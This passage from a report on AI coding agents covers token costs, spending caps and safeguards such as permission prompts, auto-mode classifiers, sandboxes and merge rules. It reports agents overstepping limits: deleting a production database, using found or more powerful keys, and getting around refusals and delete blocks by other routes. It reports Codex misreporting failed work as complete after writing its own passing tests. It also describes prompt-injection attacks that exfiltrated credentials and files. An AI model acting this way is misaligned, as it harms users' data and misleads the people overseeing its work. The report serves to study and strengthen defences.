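| Apple, some engineers before October | $300 a day | $6,300 |
| Apple, the same engineers since October | $200 a day | $4,200 |

Most programmers probably spend much less than any of these amounts. Claude Code costs an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month, and 90% of users spend less than $30 on a day when they use it, according to Anthropic documentation cited in *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* (Rojas, 2026).

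A lower spending cap won't necessarily reduce the bill much. eWeek's *Apple Reportedly Cuts Engineers’ AI Spending Cap by 33%* gives the example of an engineer who already spends $150 a day, for whom a cut from $300 to $200 saves nothing. Some Apple employees said few of their colleagues had come close to the old limit.

Caps mainly restrict heavy users, who may be the wrong group to target. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens, but at most about 36% of their spending was unrelated to commits, compared with about half for the other two-thirds. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest making each request cheaper before limiting usage.

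To cut its AI costs, Uber sends small tasks to cheaper models and limits interactive sessions to 400,000 tokens, even with models that can handle a million, according to Mills (2026) in *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*. Programmers can see what a session is costing as they work. Because they often left sessions idle for more than five minutes, Uber also switched to a cache that lasts an hour.

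Weekly agent requests at Uber have grown 9.4 times since February, and total AI spending has been stable since April. Because these periods start at different times, the saving may look larger than it was. On the same model, the cost of 1,000 requests fell by nearly 34% from its April peak, so the same money buys about 50% more requests (1 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 1.5). The rest of the growth must have come before April or from cheaper requests, such as those to smaller models.

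In August, Naga said that Uber had reduced costs through better engineering, not by restricting access (Fortune, 2026). The $1,500 cap seems to contradict this, but the claim could still be true if few employees ever reached the cap. Uber introduced the cap and the engineering changes within a few months of each other, so its figures can't separate their effects.

Infobae's *Amazon le pidió a sus ingenieros que dejen de usar tanta IA* (2026) reports that since July each Microsoft division has had a token budget and employees have been able to see their own spending. Microsoft also made a cheaper model the default. Meta has considered budgets for engineers too. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that an engineer's AI use could come to cost as much as employing them, according to Kumari's *Beyond tokenmaxxing* (2026).

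### What Copilot users reported after June 2026

After GitHub started charging Copilot users by the token on June 1, many of them described the effects on forums and social media. Someone whose credits ran out in three days has much more reason to post than someone who noticed no difference, so we can't infer the usual effect from these examples.

Some users were on course to use up their monthly credits within days. *The Agentic Bill Comes Due* reports that one Pro+ subscriber wrote of using 8% of the month's 7,000 credits in two hours of work. At that rate, the allowance would last 25 hours, or about three working days. Another used 1,180 credits in a single session without solving the problem. Jacobs describes a couple of commits that used 5,000 credits.

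Other users changed how they worked. Henri Kinnunen reported using only 161 credits in a productive day by asking for small, specific changes. Even at that rate, a Pro subscriber would run out after nine working days, though a Pro+ subscriber would have plenty left. Neil Hewitt warned against keeping one conversation going for three days, because of the cost of resending it.

Several people planned to leave Copilot, at least for part of each month. One intended to use up the Pro+ credits in the first week and then buy tokens through OpenRouter, a service that offers many models and lets credits roll over for up to a year. Jacobs mentions a developer who connected a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and estimated that 15 million tokens cost about seven cents. These posts mostly describe plans and first impressions, so it's unclear from them how many people left for good.

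Some individuals could avoid metered prices. In June, Willison estimated that his monthly use would cost about $1,000 at Anthropic's token prices and another $1,000 at OpenAI's, but he paid each company $100 for a subscription. Those plans weren't available to large companies such as Uber. A small business that qualifies for one could therefore pay much less than a large company for the same work, as long as it stays within the plan's limits.

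None of these accounts shows whether metering made individuals or small firms less likely to adopt agents. GitHub could study this by using its logs to compare annual customers who stayed on the old scheme with customers who had to switch, before and after June. The comparison would be imperfect, because annual customers may be more committed to Copilot and the old scheme also became more expensive. A better test would randomly assign new customers to a flat fee or metered prices.

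### Tests, reviews and runaway sessions

Metering gives programmers a financial reason to skip checks, which could make agents' work less safe. An automated review costs about $1.50 on GitHub's default setting, so ten would use up a Pro subscriber's monthly allowance. The shop could save $1.50 by merging the rename without an automated review, but its token bill wouldn't show that the sales report had broken.

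The idea that people respond this way is conjecture. The Copilot users quoted above didn't mention dropping tests or reviews, but they were complaining about credits and may not have thought to mention it. Ensar Seker, a security chief quoted in IT Brew's *AI pricing models are evolving*, predicted that developers might save AI for more valuable jobs, including code review. That is also a guess, made before the new prices took effect.

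There is better evidence that companies have moved some work to cheaper models, since Uber and Microsoft have both done so. The effect on quality is unclear. A small model may be adequate for changing the text on a button, but less so for changing a login page. Mills reports Uber's costs and requests, but these figures would look just as good if the cheaper models were making more mistakes.

In the JetBrains records, 12% of engineers' commits concerned bugs after weeks in which they had spent unusually heavily for their output, compared with 13% after their other weeks. The difference might have been larger if the extra tokens had gone toward much better testing. This is only weak evidence about whether higher spending prevents bugs, because many bugs take longer than a week to appear and a colleague may fix them.

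Spending limits can also catch an agent that has gone wrong. Shopify, which makes software for online stores, cuts off an employee's access when their spending jumps within a day. The employee can restore it if the jump was deliberate. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that these "circuit breakers" had caught runaway agents and exposed bugs in the company's systems. He gave no numbers, so it is unclear how often they do this.

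Under Uber's $1,500 cap, an agent that got stuck in a loop on the first of the month could spend the programmer's entire monthly budget for that tool before the cap stopped it. Shopify's system responds to a sudden change, so it can stop the agent much earlier.

Rewarding token use may carry risks. An engineer at Meta told Gergely that careless AI-written code seemed to have caused some outages, and that at least one programmer had apparently cared more about the quantity of code than its quality. This is one person's impression, and the outages might have happened even without a leaderboard.

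Spending limits don't protect against harm that takes almost no tokens. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database with one request, far too little activity to trigger a circuit breaker.

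## Tests of permission prompts, sandboxes and review rules

An agent working on the shop's rename would face several safeguards. A permission prompt or an automatic check can stop an action before it happens, a sandbox limits what the agent can reach, a spending cap ends the session, and tests and reviewers examine the finished change. The data on permission prompts are much better than those on code review, but most of the prompt data come from Anthropic, which sells the product it measured.

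### How people answer permission prompts

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to figures the company published in August 2026. These rates don't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% of the commands were harmless.

An experiment by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

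Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop is a difference between groups of people, and those with long sessions may have been less careful from the start. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. A programmer would probably be more careful with their own customer database, but even if programmers caught dangerous commands at twice the testers' rate, nearly three-quarters would get through.

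Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a prompt takes ten seconds to read properly. A user who reads every prompt then spends nearly three hours on harmless commands for each dangerous one, and approving a command without reading it is almost always harmless.

Users who read a permission prompt may still not see what it allows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows any code in that file to run. Inadequate user review was a factor in 105 of the paper's 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. At PocketOS, the word "volumeDelete" in a prompt might have alarmed the founder, but the volume's ID gave no sign that it held production data.

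Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to approve fewer individual actions and intervene when something looks wrong, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the beginning. Interrupting works only if someone is watching and has time to react, and nobody would have had time during a nine-second deletion.

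Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always check its actions carefully before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, which may be because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The sample wasn't representative.

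*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns vendors against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent either. One interviewee had refused several requests, and the agent continued in a different way.

Asking users fewer, larger questions may help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some users probably reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger. Still, the shop's owners would have a better chance of protecting the delivery label by reading one plan that lists the files than by answering thirty prompts.

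### Automatic approval

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code now starts in auto mode on every plan, which leaves most permission decisions to a classifier.

The agent can read files, search the project and edit files in the project folder without a check, since the user can undo those edits through the project's history. Commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. The classifier's fast first stage errs toward blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first flagged. Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but hides the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the decision.

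The error rates in this table are all the vendor's own.

| Test cases | Number | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the experiment with testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |

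The 17% is the most relevant figure for accidents like the one at PocketOS. With only 52 cases, though, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

Having a tired human review commands as well as the classifier adds little protection. In the experiment, testers rejected only six dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

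An independent test on harder cases gave much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests, many of them vague, such as a request to clean up old jobs on a shared computer system where other people had similar jobs. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. The classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that it did check.

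The rest of the misses were file edits, which skip the classifier. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting old stored files, it often edited the list of those files instead, which had the same effect. The test may exaggerate this gap, because its simulated systems kept their records in text files inside the project folder. The shop wouldn't store its customer database that way, but it might store its server settings that way.

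Ji and colleagues say their rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their test also dates from April. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, after the safety company Apollo Research attacked it with artificial examples, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the work could explain some of the gap.

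Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test three Claude models in auto mode against prompt injection, and none of the 720 attack attempts succeeded. But the average success rate was only 0.09% when the newest models ran without extra safeguards, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

Auto mode's default rules would probably have blocked the PocketOS agent when it looked for another key, because they cover agents that search for new credentials after a login error. Anthropic still advises users to manually review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems.

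### Written rules and enforced limits

Many teams put a file of rules in the project and expect the agent to obey it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared such a file with a gate, a simple program that blocks forbidden requests before they reach a service. The agents ran without permission prompts. In one scenario, similar to the PocketOS incident, the agent's login details had expired, but it could use a more powerful key and a way to delete data.

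Agents tried to cross a boundary in five of the 90 runs with the gate, three without the rules file and two with it. All five runs used OpenCode with the same DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. Another 45 runs had no gate and used a neutral file of the same length as the rules file. Forbidden requests reached the service in seven of them.

An error in Dhuri's script left the gate on in every run that tested the rules file against the service, so the study can't show how well the rules would have worked alone. They may have had some effect. Without the file, OpenCode used a key it had found in the project in all five runs. With the file, it tried once, and the gate stopped it. Five runs are too few to be sure. The result also shows that the gate blocked certain requests but didn't stop OpenCode from using a found key for others.

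A written rule is text in the prompt, so whether the model follows it depends on the rest of the context, including the task and error messages. The rule can also disappear when the harness summarizes a long conversation. A gate or sandbox works the same way whatever the model generates.

The difference also matters when someone has tricked the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting in a prompt that included, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud login details to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that checks actions against the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect, because the request came from the user. A sandbox could have kept the login file out of reach or blocked the outgoing connection.

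### Limits on access

The operating system enforces the limits of Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why these limits have to cover both files and network connections. Without network limits, an agent could send out any secret it can read, and without file limits, it could change the system to get around the network limits. Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. That figure measures convenience and doesn't show how many accidents the sandbox prevented.

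Sandboxes fail mostly because of what people choose to allow. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, could connect only to approved sites, including Anthropic's own service. In one reported attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key to that service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The sandbox worked as designed, but approving the site also allowed uploads to any account there. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry an outside key.

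Teams can also keep keys away from the agent. In the web version of Claude Code, the agent has only a limited key for saving its work. A separate program outside the sandbox checks that the agent is saving to the right branch and then attaches the real key, which the agent never receives and so can't misuse. For its own service, Railway recommends a connection that uses short-lived keys and lets the user choose which projects an agent can reach, as Abdelwahab describes.

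The table applies each limit to the PocketOS deletion.

| Limit | Effect at PocketOS | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with a list of approved sites | Blocks the request, unless Railway is on the list | An approved site may allow more than the user intended |
| Separate staging and production | No effect, because the key worked in both | Needs separate keys too |
| Narrow key | A key that only changes web addresses can't delete a volume | The cloud company has to offer one |
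| Short-lived key | A key left in an old file has probably expired | A key for the current session still works |
| Delayed deletion | The founder restores the volume within 48 hours | Doesn't cover overwritten data |
| Backup stored elsewhere | The deletion still happens, but the disruption is shorter | Anything newer than the backup is lost |

Delayed deletion also doesn't cover commands run inside a database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer who had deleted part of a live database with such a command asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. A forum reply called the two cases very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume through Railway, which keeps a snapshot for such cases. Railway's systems treat a command run inside the database as ordinary use.

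Apart from Dhuri's small test, these limits have less experimental evidence than the classifier does. The case for them rests mostly on how they work, which anyone can check. For example, the shop's owners could log in with the agent's key and try to delete a test database, and if that fails, it will fail for the agent too.

### Spending caps

In their test, Ji and colleagues capped each run at $5 and ten minutes. The 127 completed sessions cost $16.09 in total, or about 13 cents each, so the spending cap was nearly 40 times the average. A cap that high seldom interrupts useful work, but it limited the maximum bill for all 128 runs to $640.

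The shop could set its cap in the same way, at several times the cost of similar jobs.

### Checks on the finished change

Once the agent reports success, the most reliable check is a set of tests that it can't edit. In Dhuri's study, for example, Codex passed 99.0% of the hidden tests without the rules file and 67.7% with it. Two rules in the file conflicted on these tasks. One was to include a code with each request so that the service could recognize duplicates, and the other was to do exactly what the task specified.

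Codex added the codes, wrote tests that expected them, and passed its own tests. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported the task complete although it had failed more than half of the hidden tests. All 11 steps were in four projects where later steps built on earlier ones, so they don't show how often this would happen elsewhere. The hidden tests also reflected Dhuri's view of which rule should take precedence.

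For the shop, comparing the sales report before and after the rename could be such a test, if last month's copy is stored where the agent can't change it. But somebody has to think of checking the report. Scanners also take little effort to run at this stage, although they overlook missing access checks.

The evidence for keeping pull requests small is indirect. Bodkin and colleagues found that reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines on longer pull requests, but that doesn't show how many faults they missed. The rename would be hard to split by file because a partial rename breaks the website. The agent could instead add the new name alongside the old one, switch the files over in small groups, and then remove the old name. The website would keep working after each step, and a reviewer would never have to check thirty files at once.

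Review bots can catch many faults, but they also raise many false alarms. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested automated review on 110 pieces of code with known defects. The reviewer read each piece eight times and blocked 33 of them at least once. When the researchers told it to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, it blocked 67, but the share of correct code it blocked rose by 20.7 percentage points.

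Whether that instruction is worthwhile depends on what share of the changes are faulty. If 100 of 1,000 reviewed changes contain a serious fault, then at the measured rates the instruction would catch about 31 more faulty changes and block about 186 more sound ones, or six more false alarms for each extra catch. If 500 were faulty, it would catch about 155 more and wrongly block 104 more.

Programmers who see six false alarms for every real fault may start to dismiss the bot's warnings, much as users click through permission prompts. Reading each change eight times would also raise the cost from $1.50, GitHub's estimate for one review, to $12.

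In another of the paper's tests, which involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four readings, the same instruction raised detection by 20.9 points and had a smaller effect on false alarms, which rose by 8.0 points. However, asking the same system for a second opinion may not help much. When the system wrote a test that wrongly rejected correct code, generating more tests didn't reliably expose the mistake.

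There seem to be no similar figures for people who review agent-written code. Anthropic's testers judged single commands, which is a different task from reading a change to a whole project. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite research in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. If reviewers do that, a human review adds little to the tests. A proper comparison would give bots and experienced programmers the same set of agents' pull requests, some with planted faults and some without, so that false alarms could be measured too.

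Until someone runs that comparison, the best argument for naming a human reviewer is that this person has information the bot lacks. The shop's longest-serving programmer, for example, might remember the delivery company's label or the old sales script. Naming a reviewer also keeps colleagues from assuming that someone else has read the change.

### Merge rules by risk

Since no team can read every change with the same care, some sort them by risk. Under Anthropic's default rules for auto mode, for example, the agent may save work to its own branch, but the classifier blocks it from changing the main branch directly, releasing code to production or skipping a safety check. A team at Adobe lets agents build and check pricing pages without supervision, but engineers review the finished pull requests.

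Little evidence has been reported on how well such rules work. Gusto, another company that uses auto mode, says the classifier blocks at least one action in about 10% of sessions, but some of those actions may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show how much damage the rules prevent. He and colleagues studied a software company whose records end soon after it began approving some pull requests automatically, so the records contain little evidence about the effect.

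A software team writing its own rules could ask how likely its tests are to reveal a fault, and whether anyone could undo the damage. The rules below are one possible result. They follow from the evidence on security flaws, deletions and review, but nobody has tested them as a set.

| Change | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Wording on a help page, or a new test that leaves old ones alone | Merges automatically after the tests pass |
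| Ordinary feature or refactoring with good tests | Review bot and one programmer |
| Login, payments, customer data or new outside software | Named senior reviewer |
| Existing tests, server settings, or the merge rules themselves | Named senior reviewer |
| Deleting or restructuring live data | A senior programmer runs it, after restoring a backup as a test |

The files a change touches are a better guide to its row than the number of lines changed. One of the faults in the translation of Bun was a single wrong number, and a one-line edit to a settings file can expose a database. A program can also check automatically which files a change touches. The agent shouldn't choose the row itself, since it could wrongly label a risky change as routine.

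The shop's rename would fall under several of these rules. Most of the thirty files need review by a bot and one programmer. The file with the delivery company's label affects every order, so the owners may want their senior programmer to approve it. Changing the database column should be a separate job that the programmer runs after testing the backup, using a key that the agent never has.
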